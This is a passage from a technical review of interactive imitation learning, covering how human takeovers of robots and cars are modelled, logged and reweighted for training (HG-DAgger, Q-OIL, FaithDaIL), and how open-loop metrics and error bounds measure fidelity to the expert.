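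The model did better as a stand-in for people when comparing learning methods. Four participants supervised six methods on two tasks, and the researchers ranked the methods by final success. When they repeated the training with the progress-based gate in place of the people, they got the same ranking. Neither the action-quality rule nor random takeovers matched the human ranking as well. The agreement is encouraging, but it is based on only four people. Three of the six methods are versions of the same algorithm, and two others failed to learn in the time allowed, so the order of those two probably means little.

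### Corrections are often poor demonstrations

HG-DAgger copies what people do once they have control, which makes sense if they do it well. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked by comparing n(s, a), the estimated number of steps needed to finish after action a in state s, with the same number for the best action a*:

n(s, a) / n(s, a*)

On a scale where a perfect action scores 1, the human corrections averaged 3.16, while ordinary human demonstrations of the same tasks averaged 1.91. In 83% of the interventions, the robot moved towards the goal more slowly than the reference policy would have, and in 30% it ended up further from the goal than when the person took over. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

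These numbers depend on the learned value function, which is probably least reliable for actions that the reference policy rarely takes. The score also rates one action at a time and assumes the reference policy continues afterward, so an average above 3 seems surprisingly high and may include substantial estimation error. The participants had to work through a hand controller and two camera views, which may have made them clumsier than someone guiding a robot by hand. Still, corrections scored worse than demonstrations for every participant. *ROVE* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots, also assumes that takeovers vary in quality, because such robots are hard to control remotely.

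Danger can increase just after a human takes over, even when the correction is good. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead, and calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch to manual control than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch. The drivers weren't necessarily at fault, since a car takes time to slow down. Taking control therefore doesn't always end the danger immediately, and a correction can include states the expert would rather avoid.

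The third finding of Teegavarapu and colleagues, that corrections often follow a different solution from the one the learner settles on, has weaker support than the other two. Across about 40,000 correction steps, the value function rated the fully trained policy's actions at least as highly as the human's actions in the same states, but poor corrections would produce the same pattern. Teegavarapu and colleagues argue for different solutions because the humans and the trained policy had similar success rates, around 70–80%. However, a person can succeed slowly with the same grasp that the robot uses quickly. Both explanations are probably true of some corrections. To tell which applies, an engineer would have to look at the runs and check, for instance, whether the person and the policy grasp the object from the same side.

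It is unwise to copy such uneven corrections exactly, but they usually point in a useful direction. Q-OIL, the algorithm that came out of the study, therefore uses them to suggest what a robot should try. Every step under human control earns a small bonus, b, on top of the reward for completing the task. Adding the bonus naively would teach the robot to value the mistakes that made people take over, because reinforcement learning passes rewards back to the steps that led to them.

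Q-OIL avoids this with two value functions, or critics. The first, Q_task, learns from the task reward r alone. The second, Q_opt, learns to predict

r + b · 1[the human was in control] + γ · Q_task(next state, next action)

Since the last term comes from the task critic, the bonus applies at the correction and doesn't spread to earlier steps. The policy learns to choose actions with high Q_opt values and has a weak incentive to imitate the corrections as well. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus appears in a smaller share of the data and has less influence.

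In tests with a two-armed robot, Q-OIL learned to put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of trials, while the best competing method never completed the task. Q-OIL also poured coffee beans into a beaker in seven trials out of ten, compared with three for the competing method. But the algorithm lets the policy abandon the supervisor's method as soon as another scores better, so we can't tell from a high success rate whether the policy acts as the supervisor would.

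### Late takeovers

People also react late. They get distracted, can't spot a small error until it has grown, or wait to see whether the system will recover. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the expert takes over just before it would crash, the robot learns how to avoid trees but not how to stay on the path.

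In their model, each of the learner's errors has a cost, c*, and the expert keeps a running total over the last w steps. The expert takes over when

sum from i = t − w to t of c*(s_i, a_i) > α

Here α is the expert's tolerance and is unrelated to the α in the progress model. Suppose the robot drifts, and each step of drift adds 0.5 to the total compared with α. An attentive expert with a tolerance of 1 takes over at the third step, and a distracted one with a tolerance of 4 takes over at the ninth. A single serious error can exceed either tolerance at once.

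The engineers can't observe the costs or the tolerance, so they ask the expert how late each takeover was. People are bad at giving exact figures for this, and the scale has only four levels:

| Level | State of things at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | The learner has made a minor mistake |
| 2 | It has made a serious mistake, such as one that will cause a crash within ten steps |
| 3 | It will fail unless the expert acts immediately |
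| 4 | It has already crashed, or the expert can't save it |

The method, Learning from Delayed Interventions, uses these labels to train a cost function on pairs of driving stretches. A stretch that ended in a level 3 takeover should have a higher total cost than any stretch that the expert let pass at level 3 or below. The method also adds random noise to the expert's own actions and trains the function to assign each noisy action a cost equal to the size of the noise, which turned out to be essential. The policy then learns to imitate the expert's corrections and to keep the learned cost low everywhere, including in the steps before a takeover.

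Human experts supervised the learner in three simulated traffic scenes, though the paper doesn't report how many experts took part. On a four-lane highway, 34% of runs with the new method ended in failure, such as a crash or leaving the road, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger and 100% for Expert Intervention Learning. Expert Intervention Learning counts driving from well before a takeover as good, and Zhu and colleagues think that late takeovers led it to count unsafe driving as good too.

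The new method's advantage over HG-DAgger was smaller at a roundabout, where the failure rates were 24% and 36%, and at an intersection, where they were 40% and 45%. At the intersection, HG-DAgger completed the turn about as often as the new method. Part of the highway result came from extra runs without any supervision, which the new method can learn from. Without those runs, its highway failure rate rose to 50%.

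The delays were also partly artificial. The researchers gave the experts a target level of delay, which they raised as the policy improved, to imitate growing trust. They report that unplanned delays also occurred and that the experts sometimes took over too late to prevent a crash. When they trained on the target levels instead of the experts' own labels, the failure rate on the highway rose from 34% to 58%, which is good evidence that the experts' labels are worth collecting.

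To measure the effect of delay by itself, Zhu and colleagues used Humanoid, a simulated body with too many joints for a person to control. The expert was a program with a known cost function. They trained HG-DAgger on three equally large sets of corrections that differed in how late the takeovers came. The average reward was 4165 with low delay, 3714 with average delay and 3343 with high delay. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) reports a comparable experiment with a drawer-opening task. With the moment of takeover fixed at six different points, the same amount of expert data led to different success rates. Neither experiment involved a person deciding when to step in, but both show that late corrections can be less useful for training even when the corrections themselves are competent.

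The delay model gives every action under expert control a cost of zero, as if the expert always acted perfectly. The robot study makes this assumption look doubtful. A method that combined the delay labels with some allowance for poor corrections would be more realistic.

### What it means when nobody takes over

In most of a typical log, the learner acts on its own while the expert watches. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, try to learn from those stretches too. They start from the observation that a supervisor usually has to decide whether to intervene before seeing the robot's next action. Suppose a robot arm is moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter, and the person takes over because they expect the arm to hit the jar. If the jar were plastic, they might not bother, because less would be at stake.

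The model compares what the person would do with what they expect the robot to do. Let π_H(a | s) be the probability that the person would choose action a, Q(s, a) the value of that action, and π̂ the person's mental picture of the robot's policy. The probability of a takeover in state s is

sum over a of π_H(a | s) · Φ(Q(s, a) − mean over a' ~ π̂ of Q(s, a') − c)

The constant c is the effort of taking over. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability, which is 0.5 for zero, higher for positive numbers and lower for negative ones. A model that uses Φ this way is a probit model.

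Suppose the person's own action would be worth 10, they expect the robot's action to be worth 7 because of the glass jar, and c is 2. The chance of a takeover is then Φ(1), or 84%. With a plastic jar, they might expect the robot's action to be worth 9, which lowers the chance to Φ(−1), or 16%. The chance is also 16% with the glass jar if taking over is harder and c is 4. A log with few takeovers can therefore mean that the learner was doing well or that the controls were awkward to reach.

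Korkmaz and Bıyık train two neural networks together, one for the policy and one for the person's mental picture of the robot, so that the model's takeovers match those in the log. The same model generated the takeovers in their simulations, so the good results there don't show that people behave this way. More informative evidence comes from a study in which ten participants supervised a real robot arm that had to fit a block through a hole. The participants were in control for roughly 30–40% of the time. The model predicted their takeovers better than the assumption that nobody would intervene or a neural network trained directly on earlier takeovers.

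The model uses only the current state, although Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait and see before they act. They also assume that the person understands the robot accurately.

The three models of the gate differ in what they say about the same log:

| Model | The expert takes over when | How far back it looks | What a quiet stretch suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost progress | the learner has lost ground | 9 steps, as fitted | the learner was probably not losing ground |
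| Accumulated cost | errors add up to more than the expert tolerates | a chosen window, such as 30 steps | errors stayed below the expert's tolerance at the time |
| Expected benefit | the expert's action looks much better than the robot's | the current state only | taking over wasn't worth the effort |

Suppose a car drifts for nine steps before the driver takes the wheel. Under the first model, the driver was judging the whole stretch. Under the second, the driver may have been inattentive and would otherwise have objected at step three. Under the third, only the expected next action mattered. Which steps an engineer should count as bad depends on which model is right, and the timing alone can't show that. Only the progress model has been fitted to a detailed record of when people intervene and compared with the rule that they react to single actions, so it is the best default for robot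 tasks like those in the study. For a supervisor who has other work to do, the delay model is probably more accurate.

None of the three allows for people who supervise in quite different ways. Guo and colleagues found four groups among their 20 participants. The first rarely stepped in but finished the task themselves when they did, the second stepped in often, and the third intervened briefly and handed control back. The fourth almost never intervened, so we can learn very little from their lack of interventions about what they would have accepted.

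People also intervene differently as they gain experience. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of its programming agent Claude Code, found that new users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users were also more likely to let it work without approving each action first. Anthropic attributes this to a shift from checking every step in advance to watching and stepping in when needed. A rise in interruptions therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is getting worse.

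### Preparing a log for training

Engineers can avoid much of this ambiguity by recording a little more at the time. At a minimum, the log should mark who was in control at every step and keep the learner's proposed action next to the human's. It should also record how control changed hands, whether through a pedal, a button or the system shutting itself off. It helps to store when the person first touched the controls as well as when control officially switched. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering that Wang and Zhou analysed, the driver began to act before the switch. The typical gap was only 0.08 seconds, but human input at any steps within it is labelled as the learner's.

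Next, the engineers should estimate the delay. The four-level scale is quick to use, and Zhu and colleagues note that the expert can fill it in after data collection ends, for instance while watching a replay. For tasks other than driving, the levels will need new descriptions.

The steps just before a takeover belong in a separate category. They shouldn't go into the training data as examples of good behaviour, but labelling them all as bad is also risky. When Zhu and colleagues labelled the whole 30-step window before each takeover as bad, the resulting policy performed poorly, presumably because many of those steps were harmless. The delay label can help decide how much of the window to set aside. The first second or so of a correction may also need to be set aside if the situation was still getting worse.

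The expert should give a reason for each takeover, ideally straight after the run. A short list of reasons is enough to start with: a mistake, no progress, preference, precaution, or something outside the learner's job. Guessing later from video is unreliable even for simple categories. When members of Wang and Zhou's team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, their labels matched the originals 79% of the time. Corrected for chance agreement, the score was 0.53, where 1 is perfect. Those categories were visible events such as turns and lane changes, and a driver's motives would be harder to judge. The expert's account can also be mistaken, but it can at least distinguish a left turn made to avoid a pothole from one made out of habit.

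Finally, the log should record the date of each takeover and the name or code of the person who made it. Guo and colleagues trained a separate model to predict each group's takeovers, and each model generally did best on its own group. The exception was the group that rarely stepped in, which had supplied only 11 steps of human control. A model trained on frequent interveners predicted that group's takeovers better than the group's own model did. When there are so few takeovers, engineers may need to combine several people's data for training, but they should keep the labels in the log so they can still test the policy against each person separately.

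## Training on a log that mixes human and machine actions

Even a carefully labelled log consists mostly of the learner's own steps. In a driving test in the MetaDrive traffic simulator, reported in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025), people controlled the car for 14,600 of 40,000 steps. A policy fitted to all 40,000 would mostly learn to repeat what the learner already did, including the mistakes that led to takeovers. Dropping the learner's 25,400 steps avoids this but discards most of the evidence about how the car responds and which actions the supervisor allowed.

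In an invented example, a car comes up behind a slower vehicle 100 times and either continues or brakes. The learner's observation is the same each time.

| Who acted | Continue | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Human, during takeovers | 4 | 36 |
| Learner | 56 | 4 |
| Whole log | 60 | 40 |

The human braked in 90% of their steps, but a policy fitted to the whole log brakes only 40% of the time.

### Keeping the corrections, or counting them more

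HG-DAgger discards the learner's steps, so in this example it learns to brake 90% of the time. It worked on a real car for Kelly and colleagues, but it has done badly in MetaDrive. When a person replaced a program as the expert in *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), HG-DAgger did only slightly better than plain cloning, although the person tried hard to correct the learner. In the Proxy Value Propagation tests, its policy completed 4% of test drives after training on 39,000 human steps, while cloning's completed 7% after 30,000.

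Korkmaz and Bıyık object that methods of this kind ignore the feedback in the steps where nobody intervened. Intervention Weighted Regression, a method from 2020, keeps those steps but limits their influence. It draws half of each training batch from the human's steps and half from the learner's, so corrections make up half of the training however rare they are. The learner's steps keep the new policy close to the previous one. In the example, the probability of braking becomes

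0.5 · (36/40) + 0.5 · (4/60) = 0.48

In the same MetaDrive tests, this method completed 46% of drives with 35,800 human steps, so the learner's own driving was apparently worth keeping. But the half-and-half split is a convention. An engineer can get any braking probability between 7% and 90% by changing the split, and nothing about the driver determines which is right.

Reinforcement-learning systems make similar choices. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), HIL-SERL stores each correction both with the demonstrations and with the robot's general experience, so training can draw it from either. E2HiL selects steps by their estimated effect on how random the policy's choices are. Proxy Value Propagation gives high values to the human's actions and low values to the actions the human overrode, then uses reinforcement learning to spread those values to the remaining steps. Its policy completed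 85% of the MetaDrive drives, while the human drivers completed 97%. These methods are all designed to get more from scarce corrections, and none is designed to reproduce how often the human takes each action.

### Measuring the distance to the human alone

Ling and colleagues call their method Faithful Dynamic Imitation Learning (FaithDaIL). By "faithful" they mean that the policy should imitate only the human expert, even though it also trains on the learner's steps.

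The method compares three occupancies: d_π for the policy in training, d_H for the human and d_B for the whole log. It measures the gap between policy and human with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as the policy does things that are rare for the human:

D_KL(d_π || d_H) = mean over (s, a) ~ d_π of log(d_π / d_H)

Computing this directly is awkward, because d_π changes whenever the policy does. Multiplying and dividing by d_B inside the logarithm splits it in two:

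log(d_π / d_H) = log(d_B / d_H) + log(d_π / d_B)

Averaging both sides over the policy's own visits gives

D_KL(d_π || d_H) = mean over (s, a) ~ d_π of log(d_B / d_H) + D_KL(d_π || d_B)

The ratio d_B / d_H now involves only recorded data. Reversing its sign turns it into a reward:

r(s, a) = log(d_H / d_B)

A pair has a positive reward if it is more common in the human's data than in the whole log, and a negative one if it is less common. Minimising the divergence from the human is therefore the same as maximising the average reward minus a penalty, D_KL(d_π || d_B), for differing from the log.

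With only one situation, the occupancies are the action frequencies. The reward is log(0.10/0.60) = −1.79 for continuing and log(0.90/0.40) = +0.81 for braking. Without the penalty, the best policy would always brake. The penalty preserves the human's occasional decision to continue, because always braking has a reward of 0.81 and a penalty of 0.92, for a total of −0.11. Braking 90% of the time has an average reward of 0.55 and a penalty of 0.55, for a total of zero, which is the highest possible.

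The same answer comes from reweighting the log. Each step gets the weight exp(r), which is 0.167 for continuing and 2.25 for braking:

0.60 · 0.167 = 0.10 and 0.40 · 2.25 = 0.90

The weight depends on the action, not on who performed it. The learner's four brakes count 2.25 each, the same as the human's, while the human's four decisions to continue count only 0.167 each.

Keeping only the corrections also gives 90%, with much less work. The reweighted log can't contain more information about the driver's braking than the 40 human steps that determined the weights. Correcting for the mixture could have an advantage only in tasks with many steps, where one action leads to the next situation.

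In a real task, nobody knows the occupancies, so engineers have to estimate the ratio, often by training a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) does this to clean up corrupted datasets. If the classifier is trained on equal amounts of trusted and unsorted data and gives an example probability c of being trusted, the ratio is c / (1 − c). For braking, an ideal classifier would give a c of about 0.69, which corresponds to the ratio of 2.25. That method assigns one weight to a whole run, whereas FaithDaIL weights single steps, which suits a log where control switches between human and machine partway through a run. Neither method helps much where the human has no data. If d_H is zero, the exact reward is minus infinity, and any finite estimate is the classifier's extrapolation.

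### From the reward to a policy

A policy can't choose its occupancy freely, because it has to reach a state before it can spend time there. The time it spends in each state must equal the time it starts there plus the time it arrives from elsewhere. A standard technique, Lagrangian duality, handles such constraints by attaching a price V(s) to each state. The search over occupancies then becomes a search over V, which should minimise

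(1 − γ) · mean over s ~ d_0 of V(s) + mean over (s, a) ~ d_B of f*(A(s, a))

where

A(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · V(next state) − V(s)

Here d_0 is the distribution of starting states, γ discounts later rewards as before, and f* depends on the chosen divergence (for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it is an exponential). Where the same action can lead to several next states, the formula uses their average value. Both means in the formula use recorded states, so this part of the training needs no further driving.

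V(s) estimates how human-like the driving can be from state s onwards, and A(s, a) measures whether a particular action improves on that estimate. The final step is behavioural cloning on the whole log, with each logged action weighted by w(s, a). The policy maximises

mean over (s, a) ~ d_B of w(s, a) · log π(a | s)

With the exponential form, and a suitable choice of constants, w is exp(A).

Suppose the learner twice drifted to the same spot near the edge of its lane, where V is 0. Once it steered back towards the centre, where V is 1, and once it carried on towards the kerb, where V is −1. The human took neither action, and the reward for each is −0.5. With γ = 0.9, steering back has A = −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4 and a weight of 1.49. Carrying on has A = −1.4 and a weight of 0.25, so the better action counts about six times as much in training. HG-DAgger would have discarded both. The main reason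 to correct the mixture instead of filtering it is that the learner's own steps show how to get back to the places where the human drives.

### Keeping up with a changing log

The log changes from round to round. As the learner improves, it reaches new situations and the human takes over at different points, so the learner's early mistakes become a poor guide to what it needs next. Lee, Laskey and colleagues note in *A Dynamic Regret Analysis and Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* that DAgger provably settles on a policy if the distribution of runs stays fixed, but that the loss may vary unpredictably between rounds.

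Regret compares the learner's losses with those of some better alternative. Static regret uses the best single policy for all rounds together. Dynamic regret, which Ling and colleagues try to minimise, uses the best policy for each round:

sum over i of ℓ_i(π_i) − sum over i of ℓ_i(π_i*)

where ℓ_i is the loss on the data from round i, π_i is the learner in that round and π_i* is the policy with the lowest loss on that round's data.

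Static and dynamic regret can differ widely. For example, over ten rounds, policy A might have a loss of 0 in each of the first five and 1 in each of the last five, while policy B has the reverse. A learner that uses A throughout has a total loss of 5. Its static regret is 0, because using B throughout would also have given a loss of 5, but its dynamic regret is 5, because switching from A to B after the fifth round would have given a loss of 0.

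FaithDaIL tries to adapt to changes in the log by training several learners at once. Each uses Follow the Perturbed Leader, which looks for the policy with the lowest total loss over the rounds since that learner's last restart, after adding a small random term that makes the choice less sensitive to any one round. Frequent restarts help when the log is changing quickly, but when it isn't, restarting less often makes better use of the data.

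A second rule decides how much to trust each learner. After every round it multiplies learner k's weight by

exp(−ρ · loss of learner k)

and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose two learners start with equal weights, ρ is 2, and their losses are 0.2 and 0.7. Their weights become 0.73 and 0.27. If the losses are the same in the next round, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12. The number ρ sets how quickly trust shifts.

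How well this works for large neural networks is uncertain. *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning* (2022) concludes that dynamic regret can't be minimised efficiently in the setting it studies, where the learner picks from a list of actions as a classifier would. Follow the Perturbed Leader also needs a nearly optimal policy in each round, which ordinary neural-network training can't guarantee. Using a set of learners is a sensible way to adapt to a changing log, but it doesn't guarantee low regret.

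### What the driving tests measured

Ling and colleagues tested FaithDaIL with people supervising by keyboard in MetaDrive and by steering wheel in CARLA, another driving simulator. They report better safety and task success than earlier methods, with considerably less human data, and describe its trajectories as the smoothest and safest of those compared. They also removed components of the method to see what each contributed.

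These results support the claim that the method trains good drivers, but they provide much less evidence about whether those drivers resemble the supervisor. Ling and colleagues conclude that their policy comes close to "expert performance", but two drivers can complete the same number of trips and have equally few accidents while keeping different distances, speeds and lane positions. The small car trained by Spencer and colleagues avoided collisions but passed obstacles much closer than its human teacher did. Smoothness doesn't measure resemblance either, since the policy might be smoother than the person it imitates.

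The training objective and the test therefore have different targets. Minimising D_KL(d_π || d_H) trains the policy to match the human's pattern of behaviour, including how often they visit each situation, so in principle the policy would also clip the kerb occasionally, as the driver does. The test uses safety and success, which measure progress towards a goal. An engineer could check whether the policy matches the human by comparing it with new drives by the same person.

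### Which human is the reference?

Everything in this method depends on d_H, and a log of takeovers, with its excess of trouble, is a strange place to get it. Suppose that in the whole log, the car spends 90% of its time on ordinary road and 10% close to a crash. An engineer could build the human's occupancy either from the takeovers or from complete drives by the same person, recorded separately:

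| Source of the human data | Ordinary road | Close to a crash | Reward on ordinary road | Reward close to a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 20% | 80% | −1.50 | +2.08 |
| Complete drives | 98% | 2% | +0.09 | −1.61 |

When takeovers are the reference, the reward is higher close to a crash. A policy that matched the takeover data perfectly would spend 80% of its time close to a crash, because that is where the human had control. The penalty for departing from the log doesn't remove the problem, since the reward and penalty terms combined are smallest when the policy matches d_H.

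The final cloning step removes some of the bias, because raising the weight of every action in a state by the same factor doesn't change the policy's choices there. But V carries the reward back to earlier steps, so actions that lead towards danger can gain weight.

Ling and colleagues describe a person who supervises the car and corrects it in real time, which suggests that the human data come from takeovers. Their conference slides refer only to the human's data for each round and don't specify whether these include complete drives. Their policy had good safety results, so it probably didn't learn to get into near-crashes, possibly because people often keep control for longer than an emergency requires. In the Proxy Value Propagation tests, people drove more than a third of the time, which must have included a good deal of ordinary driving.

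Even within a single situation, takeovers can misrepresent how the supervisor would drive. In the braking example, the supervisor let the learner continue without braking on 56 steps. If they would have done the same, and would also have braked on the learner's four braking steps, their true braking rate is 40%, the same as in the whole log. The 90% rate describes only the steps where something prompted them to take over, perhaps a brake light missing from the learner's observation. If they were instead inattentive during those 56 steps, their true rate could be much nearer 90%, and no weighting formula can determine which case is true.

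The reference also shifts during training. *RaC* (2025), a system for teaching robots long tasks, divides an intervention into recovery, which brings the robot back to a familiar state, and correction, which continues the task. With conventional takeovers, the data contained three to ten correction frames per recovery frame, and the share of recovery frames fell sharply in later rounds. When RaC told operators to recover first and then correct, the ratio stayed between one and two to one. A method that tracks each round's d_H will treat such shifts as changes in how the person does the task, even though only the learner or the instructions changed. RaC also ends each run after the intervention, because both the human and the policy would have influenced the states that follow.

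Letting software decide when to ask for help replaces this bias with another. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, train a system to request demonstrations where the learner still departs from the expert, and to ask less as the learner improves. This saves the supervisor effort, but the resulting data come from situations that are hard for the learner, so they are still not a representative sample of how the person drives. Simulation can hide the problem if the simulated human behaves the same way in ordinary driving and when intervening. Teegavarapu and colleagues warn more generally that design choices based on an unrealistic simulated human may not carry over to real users.

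The most direct remedy is to record some complete drives by the same expert on the same routes. These can serve as the reference for where the car should spend its time, while the corrections show what to do in trouble that the expert rarely gets into alone. The engineers have to choose how much of each to use, and they should report the proportions because these determine what counts as the human behavior the policy imitates.

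Before training, they can quickly check the reward, log(d_H / d_B), by averaging it over a few complete drives that they held back. If d_H describes the person's normal driving, the average should be zero or above, apart from estimation error. In the table's example, the average is +0.05 with complete drives as the reference and −1.43 with takeovers as the reference. A clearly negative average means the reward penalises the expert for driving normally.

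## Measuring agreement with the expert's actions

Engineers can also test the trained policy on complete drives held back from training. For each recorded moment, they give the policy the observation from the log and compare its action with the expert's. In this open-loop measurement, the car never carries out the policy's action, so the next observation also comes from the log. In closed-loop measurement, the policy drives and has to handle the results of its own actions. Open-loop measurement takes few resources and can't damage anything, but the result depends heavily on how the engineers score differences and which moments they test.

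### What each measure rewards

For a continuous action such as steering, the usual score is the mean squared error:

(1/n) · sum over i of (π(o_i) − a_i)²

As learner A showed, this score rewards the average of the expert's actions. Mean absolute error leaves out the squaring and rewards the median instead. Engineers can also count how often the policy and the expert make the same choice. If the policy gives probabilities, they can use the mean log-likelihood, which is higher when the policy gave more probability to what the expert actually did:

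(1/n) · sum over i of log π(a_i | o_i)

The four learners at the parked vehicle score as follows:

| Measure | A (hits the vehicle) | B (stops) | C (always left) | D (left 70%, right 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, lower is better | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.68 |
| Mean absolute error, lower is better | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Identical choices, higher is better | 0% | 0% | 70% | 58% |
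| Mean log-likelihood, higher is better | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | −0.61 |

A ranks first on squared error because a compromise between two valid actions is never very far from either. C ranks first on both absolute error and the rate of identical choice because always making the driver's more common choice agrees with the driver most often.

C's 70% doesn't mean that C is closer to the driver than D is. If the driver chose sides at random and drove the 100 passes again, they would match their own earlier choices 58% of the time on average, which is the same rate as D's and lower than C's. But if the driver went right only when a cyclist was on the left, a repeat under the same conditions would match much more often, and D's 58% would be low. Engineers therefore need some repeated runs by the expert to tell whether an agreement rate is high or low.

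Log-likelihood favours D. A policy that goes left with probability q scores 0.7 · log q + 0.3 · log(1 − q), which is highest when q is 0.7. C gives the right side a probability of zero, so a single right turn in the log makes its score minus infinity. Even a softened C that goes left 99% of the time scores −1.39, worse than the −0.69 of a policy that chooses each side half the time. Such a large penalty is appropriate if the target is the driver's pattern of behaviour, but it penalises C for a harmless difference if the target is passing safely.

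With continuous actions, two steering values almost never match exactly, so the engineers have to decide what counts as the same choice. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) uses a threshold to sort steering into left, straight and right. In our example, a threshold of 0.5 counts A's −0.4 as straight, and A never agrees with the driver. A threshold of 0.3 counts it as left, and A agrees 70% of the time but still hits the vehicle. Log-likelihood has a similar weakness. If the engineers treat the policy's output as the centre of a bell curve of fixed width, the policy with the highest likelihood also has the lowest squared error. Log-likelihood can favour D only if the policy can put probability in two separate places.

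Some training losses don't measure agreement with the expert's actions. Many recent robot policies generate an action by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, and their loss measures how well they repair a deliberately corrupted demonstration. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy to pick up a ball with a small robot arm and drop it in a basket. He closely followed the training of two noise-removing policies. Their loss on held-out demonstrations rose two- to fivefold, while the error in the actions they produced stayed level when there were few demonstrations and fell by up to 29% when there were many.

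### Which situations go into the test

The easiest test compares the policy's actions with the expert's on expert runs that the policy never trained on. Engineers should hold out whole runs rather than individual steps, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical and a policy could score well on one step by memorising its neighbour. This test covers only the situations the expert gets into, so it doesn't measure what the policy does after its own mistakes.

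Open-loop scores can also miss failures that don't come from drifting off course. The most common failure in Cowling's experiments was an arm that never left its rest position. The demonstrator always moved, so the closest thing in the demonstrations is the pause before the first movement. Staying still is correct during that pause, so a policy that will never start scores well there. When Cowling cut those pauses from the training data, one kind of policy went from 2 successes in 40 attempts to 34 in 70. Its open-loop scores got slightly worse, although they aren't strictly comparable because he computed them on different frames.

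Engineers can instead test the policy on held-out takeovers to see whether it would do what the expert did in trouble. This test doesn't measure ordinary driving, including whether the policy would have avoided the trouble. In the fork example of Spencer and colleagues, a learner matched every correction and still needed one on every run. The situations in the held-out takeovers also come from an earlier version of the learner, and the current version may never reach them.

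A third option is to let the policy run and then ask the expert what they would have done in each situation it reached. This tests the right situations, but every new policy needs new labels, and the expert isn't steering when they provide them. If people can't reproduce their own controls in a labelling interface, as the students in Laskey and colleagues' study could not, some of the measured disagreement will come from errors in the labels.

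An easier way to include situations away from the expert's path is to disturb the steering artificially or add cameras that point to the sides. Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 driving models in a simulator and compared each model's squared steering error with the share of trips it completed. After they discarded the half of the models with the worst errors, the strength of the correlation on ordinary expert driving was 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match. It rose to 0.54 when the test data included driving with disturbed steering, and to 0.77 when they added images from cameras pointing 30 degrees to each side. The best alternative error formula reached 0.65 on the ordinary data, so the choice of situations mattered more than the choice of formula. Their expert was a program with a full map of the town. With a human expert, someone would have to work out the right steering for the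 sideways images.

The test runs also have to come from the expert whom the claim is about. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested robot policies on four tasks. On the two tasks where different operators had recorded the training and test demonstrations, open-loop error predicted performance less strongly and less consistently. In one comparison, the policies with higher error tended to do better, though each comparison involved only four policies. The mismatch is a more basic problem for judging faithfulness, because the error then measures how far the policy's actions are from those of a different person.

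### How small errors add up

Suppose that a policy differs from the expert with probability ε at each step, averaged over the situations that the expert meets. A run lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. With J for the expected total cost of a run, Ross and colleagues give this bound for cloning:

J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + T² · ε

The square arises because the policy has T chances to make a first mistake, and a mistake can lead it to states missing from its training data, where it may keep making mistakes for up to T more steps. The bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because in some tasks the extra cost does grow quadratically with T.

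If ε is instead the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, the bound becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + u · T · ε

The recovery constant u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. DAgger aims for a low error rate in those situations. Its guarantee has the same form, with a small added constant. It requires enough rounds of training, a loss function of a suitable shape, and some policy that does well on all the data collected.

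For an error rate of 0.001 over 200 steps, the extra cost is at most 200² · 0.001 = 40 for cloning and 0.2 · u for a policy with that error rate in the situations it encounters. If the expert can undo any mistake at a cost of 5, the second bound is 1. If a single mistake can ruin the whole run, u can be as high as 200, which makes the two bounds equal. If the cost is disagreement with the expert, u is at most 1, and the policy would disagree 0.2 times per run on average. The comparison slightly favors DAgger because the situations a policy encounters are usually harder than the expert's, so an error rate of 0.001 is harder to achieve there.

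Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning can do better than the quadratic bound suggests. They consider the probability, p, that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in a run. The two follow the same course until they first disagree, so p is the same whether it is measured on the expert's runs or the learner's. If a run can earn at most R in total, the learner falls short of the expert by at most R · p. With an error rate of 0.001 per step over 200 steps, p could be as high as 0.2, and with R at 200 the shortfall is again up to 40.

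The improvement is that fewer demonstrations are needed to make p small. If the learner trains by maximising log-likelihood, p shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations and doesn't grow with the length of the run. The shortfall then grows only in proportion to R. In tests with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, longer runs didn't increase the shortfall as a share of the total reward.

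This result assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, that the learner can represent the expert's policy, and that the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as most neural-network policies do. The driver at the parked vehicle violates the first assumption, because the log contains both −1 and +1 for the same observation. Foster and colleagues show that when the expert's choices vary, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the run's length.

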